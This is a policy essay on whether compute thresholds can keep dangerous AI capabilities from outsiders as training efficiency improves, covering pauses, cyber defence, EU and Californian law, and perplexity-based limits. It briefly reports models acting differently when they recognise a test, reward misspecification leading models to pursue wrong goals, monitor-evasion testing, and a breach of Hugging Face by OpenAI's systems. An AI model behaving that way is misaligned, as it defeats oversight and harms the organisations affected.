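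Long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p and one mistake ruins the task, it has an even chance of finishing a task of this many steps:

ln 0.5 / ln p

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 50 per cent chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so an improvement of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that short tests understate the benefit of scale.

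They also ran an experiment in which models repeatedly looked up numbers in a supplied list and kept a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more steps. The benefit of size showed no sign of diminishing, though each model family had at most four sizes. Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference than size. DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete even four steps at once, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. An outsider can copy that method, so the developer with the largest model isn't the only one with an advantage on longer tasks.

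The leader's advantage in the table above can grow when measured by task length, even as the loss gap shrinks. Suppose a model's error rate per step is proportional to how far its loss is above the floor of 1.7. When the loss gap peaks, the leader's model can complete tasks about twice as long as the meek developer's. After ten years, when the loss gap has more than halved, it can complete tasks about seven times as long. The proportionality is an assumption, so these figures are only illustrative.

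Gundlach and colleagues accept that their argument may fail where models compete directly, because a slightly better model can win most of the time. They are also unsure whether it applies to reinforcement learning, in which models can learn skills beyond those in human text. Much of frontier development now uses reinforcement learning. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, versus 6 for models without this training.

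### A longer lead doesn't delay the spread

In the three-actor example, the leader always has a hundred times as much compute as the company, and the company still reaches X after three years. If the leader's compute also grew fivefold a year, the leader would reach X after about seven months instead of a year. The critical period would grow from 2 to 2.4 years, but only because it would start earlier.

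A temporary lead could still be useful. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which a few organisations have a large advantage. They suggest that heavy investment by a safety-minded organisation could give it more time to study dangerous models before they become common, but warn that the same window allows a small group to accumulate power. The extra time helps only if the leader tests its models well enough to find their dangerous capabilities, and Pilz and colleagues point out that some capabilities may become apparent only after release.

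A government can therefore rely partly on the leader's spending to keep outsiders behind, but to keep capability X from them it has to reduce their compute or slow their access to better methods. Otherwise, it has to prepare for them to reach X, which can happen soon in today's open market. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

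### If the leader pauses

The performance effect protects a lead only while the leader keeps training new models. Suppose the leader stops after a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and the company in the example keeps training with 10²⁴ FLOP. The hundredfold gap then closes in two years if algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, or in a little over four years if it improves threefold a year.

A partial slowdown lengthens this. The time to catch up is

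t = ln(gap) / (ln g_outsider − ln g_leader)

where each g is the yearly growth in that side's compute multiplied by its efficiency. If the leader still improves twofold a year while the company improves tenfold, a hundredfold gap closes in 2.9 years. If the company improves only threefold, it takes more than 11.

A pause might slow outsiders, who would have fewer new methods to copy and no new models to distil from. They could still build on each other's work, so more of them would gradually become able to match the leader's last model. Pilz and colleagues discuss a proposal for developers to pause together when they find an unacceptable danger, and think it would probably work only while few actors had the capability. A long pause might require global coordination and strict control of compute, and even that might not be enough.

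However, a paused leader still has its chips. Suppose the leader in the example stops now, before anyone has reached X, and resumes two years later. Reaching X then takes only 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the compute available to the leader, and the company is still a year away from reaching it. If the outsiders' methods are public, the leader can use them and be ahead again after one training run. Even after a pause of about two and a half years, it would have roughly six months to train the model first.

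A leader's head start offers little protection if the leader paused because it couldn't control its models. Pilz and colleagues warn that even if a leader recognises that a model is uncontrollable and never deploys it, efficiency gains will eventually let others build one. The leader would have to solve the control problem before that happens or persuade governments to delay it.

### Defending with a stronger model

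If a capability is going to spread, the leader may be able to use its better models to protect everyone else. This is most promising in cybersecurity, where the leader's model could find software flaws first. The leader can also run many more copies of its model, which could preserve an advantage even if the model were only slightly better.

The current lead in cyber capabilities is about half a year. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow tasks and about seven on longer simulated attacks. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

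Six months is enough time only if defenders can find the flaws and every affected organisation can install the fixes within it. AISI warns that the shrinking lag leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly argues that a hospital can't adapt in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

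Defenders don't always need the strongest model. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach by OpenAI's systems. It could do so because the model was open. Under an exclusive project, companies would depend on the project to supply such tools or scan their software. Pilz and colleagues add that an automated defence may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, which creates further risks.

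The spread of these capabilities hasn't yet visibly increased harm to the public. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. But three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals could miss attacks on companies and governments.

Defence is much harder in biology. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A software company can send out a fix within hours, but a treatment must be tested and manufactured before it reaches patients. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend controls on the physical steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment, which work regardless of who has the better model.

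Some of the relevant biological models may also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training DeepMind's AlphaFold took only 10²⁰ FLOP, about a three-thousandth of what GPT-3 took. At November's rental prices, that much compute costs about $200. Similar tools could help someone design a pathogen, and an outsider could train such a tool with far less compute than any of the caps discussed so far would allow.

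## Can a legal compute threshold be adjusted to keep up?

A government can lower a compute threshold as methods improve, but it would have to make large cuts every year or two. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the compute needed falls 3× to 10× a year. To keep covering that capability, the threshold would have to fall to 10²⁵ FLOP in one to two years and 10²³ in three to six. At 10²³ the law would cover ordinary university research, and a single eight-chip server could do that much computation within a year.

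### The thresholds in force

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It then has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the compute. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as systemic risks.

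The Act's drafters expected the threshold to change. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The European Parliament and the Council of member states then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months.

California's transparency law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main training run. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Starting by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, but changing them requires a new law. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but lawmakers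 removed that power.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither these laws nor the EU's thresholds bar anyone from training a large model.

### How far the line would have to fall

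To keep covering the same capability, a threshold that starts at 10²⁶ FLOP must fall to 10²⁶/gᵗ after t years, where g is the factor by which algorithmic efficiency improves each year. It must therefore fall tenfold every ln 10 / ln g years, which is 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. The table shows when each tenfold cut is needed and what it would cost to reach the new threshold, using November's rental price for an H100 and, as before, 40 per cent of peak speed.

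| Threshold | Due at g = 3 | Due at g = 10 | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Rental cost | Models newly above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | now | now | 8,000 | $200 million | Grok 4 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.1 years | 1 year | 800 | $20 million | GPT-5, o1 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years | 2 years | 80 | $2 million | Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-R1, Trinity Large |
| 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 years | 3 years | 8 | $200,000 | GPT-3, Qwen3-30B-A3B |

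A cut to 10²⁵ FLOP would still affect mainly large companies. The next cut would also affect Chinese startups and Arcee. A threshold of 10²³ would cover research that nobody now regards as frontier work. The Chinchilla experiments used about that much compute in total, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat 10²³ as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all.

Inspectors would also have more trouble finding the hardware. *The Closing Window* gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: dangerous models must need large, monitored clusters, and any model that a developer can train below the threshold must be harmless. Lowering the threshold restores only the second condition. A cluster of 80 H100s is much harder to find than one of 8,000, and Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

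A single H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. If g stayed constant, that would be enough to reach the capability in the example after about four years at g = 10 or eight at g = 3. The slower progress measured in small runs would delay this. If g dropped from 10 to 2 once the requirement reached 10²³ FLOP, it would take six years instead of four.

Distributed training could make the problem arrive sooner, because a training run can be split across clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or asking internet providers to look for patterns of data transfer that suggest distributed training. He admits that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

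Lowering a compute threshold affects only future training. Anyone who has already trained a model can keep a copy, and Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. He considers it prohibitively difficult to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a dangerous model. Regulators therefore have to lower the threshold before someone trains such a model.

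### Delays in changing the law

California illustrates how much efficiency can improve while lawmakers act. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a law that the state passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. Suppose officials find in January 2027 that a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and the legislature writes that number into law. When the law takes effect, the capability will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at g = 3 or 10²⁵ at g = 10. If a revised law replaces it a year later, the capability will by then take 1.1 × 10²⁵ or 10²⁴ FLOP.

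Lawmakers who revise the threshold once a year, using measurements that are a year old, would therefore have to set it 9 to 100 times below the compute requirement they measured. In general, the margin is the annual efficiency factor, g, raised to the number of years between the measurement and the next revision. A wide margin keeps developers from reaching the capability, but it also bans many harmless training runs.

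Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect the day the governor signs it but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. The EU's procedure is quicker than California's default because the Commission can act without a new law. The compute requirement would fall by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.8 during the three-month objection period, though the Commission also needs time to gather evidence and draft the change.

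That evidence is hard to get because developers usually keep their training compute secret. A regulator might not know how far the requirement had fallen until long afterward.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. The Chinese technology news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, attributes the figure to a post by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. It also reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that some of these models advanced the frontier. The compute figure includes post-training, according to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

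If the figures are right, most of this year's Claude models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. McCandlish concluded that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people had assumed, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. He thinks progress could speed up further as AI does more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He also said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems fell outside the scope of regulation because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold.

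When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10²⁶ a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains models more efficiently. Anthropic can't see its competitors' data, so this is a guess, and it reflects well on the company.

Anthropic reported these figures itself, and they cover most but not all models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that, before the disclosure, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP. If he was right, California's threshold still covers Anthropic's strongest models, and a developer would need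 one to two years of efficiency gains to match Mythos while staying below the threshold.

The disclosure also shows how far off an outside estimate can be. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He now thinks several of them took less than 10²⁶, which would make his guess for those at least three times too high. Part of the error may come from his assumption that Anthropic trained them in 8-bit numbers, which let a chip perform more operations per second than the 16-bit numbers he now thinks it used. A law that counts operations treats both formats alike, although an 8-bit operation takes less chip time.

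backslashN considers the news really bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish all algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another commenter infers that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's designers assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long. Nesov is less alarmed, because the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and this year's new methods save a factor of three, matching it still takes about 10²⁶. That is 8,000 H100s for a year, a cluster that is hard to hide.

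### A first filter or a fixed line

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the best-known case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can verify it. But they recommend it only as an initial filter. Models above the threshold should be subject to notification duties and tests, and the test results should help determine which safeguards they need. Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes.

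Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, was much more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called current thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models often outperform older, larger ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She proposed replacing fixed thresholds with ones that adjust as the field changes, and combining them with other indicators of risk.

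Both papers reject relying on a fixed compute threshold alone. They differ mainly on whether an imperfect signal is good enough to start with, which depends on what happens to developers who cross the threshold. If crossing it triggers tests, a threshold set too low means some developers do unnecessary testing and paperwork. The EU can also correct for a threshold set too high by individually designating models that fall below it.

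Setting a threshold wrongly does much more harm when crossing it triggers a ban. A threshold set too low stops harmless research before anyone can test the model, and one set too high lets an outsider train a dangerous model that nobody can reliably delete. Heim and Koessler's argument therefore gives little support to using thresholds to exclude developers. Anthropic's disclosure is good evidence for Hooker's complaint about fixed numbers, but McCandlish still wants a compute threshold, set lower and used alongside measures of capability and of how fast AI is accelerating research.

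### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A legislature could avoid repeated votes by writing an efficiency-adjusted threshold into the law. The threshold would start at 10²⁶ FLOP in a base year and be divided each year by the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, but nobody knows how large that gain is. After three years, the threshold would be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if officials used a gain of 3× a year and 10²³ FLOP if they used 10×. An outsider with a few million dollars could legally train a model with 37 times as much compute under the higher threshold as under the lower one.

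A single factor also doesn't account for differences in efficiency between developers. Regulators could instead ask each developer how much compute a standard training method would have needed to match its model, and apply the threshold to that amount. The developer would then have to reveal how efficient its methods are, and it would have an incentive to understate their efficiency.

A relative threshold moves with the largest training run instead. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. With 90 per cent confidence, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. They also expected the number of new models crossing each of these fixed thresholds to rise every year. A relative threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover a median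 of 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028. If other developers are getting their gains from better methods, as Anthropic is, the forecasts for the fixed thresholds may prove too high.

A relative line suits a regulator with a small staff because the workload stays steady. It would be a poor way to keep outsiders below a fixed capability, because the line rises while the compute needed for that capability falls. Suppose the largest run so far took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the line is set at a tenth of that, 5 × 10²⁵. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, the line reaches 1.25 × 10²⁷ after two years. Meanwhile, the compute needed for a capability that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls to 5.6 × 10²⁴ at g = 3 or 5 × 10²³ at g = 10. An outsider could then legally use more than 200 times the compute it needs, or 2,500 times at the faster rate.

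A threshold that rises with the leader's compute keeps outsiders behind the leader, at least in compute. A government that also wants to prevent outsiders from developing a dangerous capability would need a second threshold that falls as algorithms improve. The second threshold would soon be the stricter one.

### Computation when the model is used

A training threshold counts only the computation used to train a model, not the computation used to run it. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the attempt that passes a check. This is called inference scaling, and it can make up for less training. A company that trains a model just below a legal threshold might match a model trained above it on some tasks by using ten or a hundred times as much computation on each answer.

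The extra computation can be tiny compared with training. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, leaving aside the computation needed to relate tokens to each other in long texts. Arcee's Trinity Large uses 13 billion parameters for each token, so generating 10 million tokens takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training the model took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its users could run 5 million jobs of that length before their computation equalled the training run, and none of it would count towards a training threshold.

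Inference scaling also means that a model can become more capable after officials have classified it. Better software tools or more compute for reasoning can improve an old model without changing its training compute. A regulator who judged the model harmless based on short answers might have to test it again with longer ones.

Adding inference to the total wouldn't solve this, because the amount of computation used to run a model depends mostly on how many customers it has. A popular, harmless chatbot would cross the threshold long before a small group's dangerous project did. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments may have to monitor inference if it can make models dangerous. That is harder than monitoring training, because running a model takes far fewer chips. But Barnett adds that if a dangerous result needs a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce it, and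 inspectors would already be watching those.

### Testing capabilities or counting revenue

A government could define banned systems by what they can do, as the bill from Sanders and Casar does. More efficient training doesn't weaken such a definition, because a model that can help design a pathogen meets it whether training took 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²³.

Officials can run capability tests only once a model is at least partly trained. That is acceptable for a law about safeguards, but often too late for a ban. Testing also requires access to the model, which an outsider breaking the law won't offer. Even when a developer cooperates, the results may mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of evaluations as they improve. Capability tests therefore work best as a check on models that a compute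 threshold has missed, like the Commission's power to designate models.

Revenue is easier to measure than either. While drafting SB 53, lawmakers raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million a year. Efficiency gains don't directly weaken such a threshold, and it spares small companies the paperwork. But if the goal is to exclude developers, it has the opposite effect, because it exempts the groups that a compute barrier is supposed to stop. Arcee, for instance, would fall below any plausible revenue threshold for large developers.

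In November 2026, California's government proposed a different kind of limit that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Wiblin explains that companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, and the state could limit the fraction used by AI systems doing AI research.

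Such a cap would target the speed of efficiency gains instead of responding to them afterwards. It would apply to large companies under the state's jurisdiction, so it would mainly slow the development of new methods that outsiders could later copy. A company could still expand its automated research by buying more chips, because the cap limits the share of computing power used for that research, not the amount. Wiblin also warns that companies might relabel their research to avoid the limit. The legislature hasn't adopted any of this. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, welcomed the report and named parts of it, but not the cap.

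### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed on OpenAI's website that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of prediction error whose logarithm is the loss discussed in earlier sections. OpenAI measures it on its own codebase, before any post-training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A newer model that began to produce important mathematical results scored 0.76. If these scores are natural logarithms of perplexity, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the newer model was as uncertain as someone choosing among about 2.1.

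Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set another limit.

One advantage of limiting perplexity instead of compute is that the limit doesn't have to change when algorithms become more efficient. If a new method cuts the compute needed to reach a perplexity limit of 0.70 by a factor of ten, a compute threshold has to fall tenfold to keep up. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who isn't sure perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent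 acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

OpenAI's data suggest that developers would have little time to agree. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. The estimate is based on at most 13 models and only a few months of data after the change. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automated research.

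The main objection is that post-training can raise capability without lowering perplexity at all. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and IT之家 gives the results:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
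|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

Kaplan also worries about how developers would respond to a limit. They might put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score or pursue the wrong goals. They could also manipulate the measurement. If the test text is code, for example, a developer could leave most code out of pre-training to stay within the limit, and teach the model to program afterwards.

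Pachocki concedes several of these weaknesses. Reasoning before answering greatly improves a model's abilities but leaves its perplexity unchanged. Developers use different training data and test texts, so they would need a common method to compare results. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in loss will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so successive limits would have to be closer together.

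Kaplan favours a combination of measures over a single loss limit, including benchmarks taken after post-training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor. Kaplan and Pachocki both work for companies that their proposals would restrain, and each has published data that help competitors. But their companies may rank differently on loss and on capability, so each company has an interest in which measure the industry adopts.

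Both proposals are meant for a handful of large developers who agree to share their results, and neither would do much to exclude an outsider who refuses. An inspector needs access to the model to measure its perplexity or capability, but can estimate the most FLOP a cluster could have performed from the number of chips and how long they ran, even if the owner says nothing.
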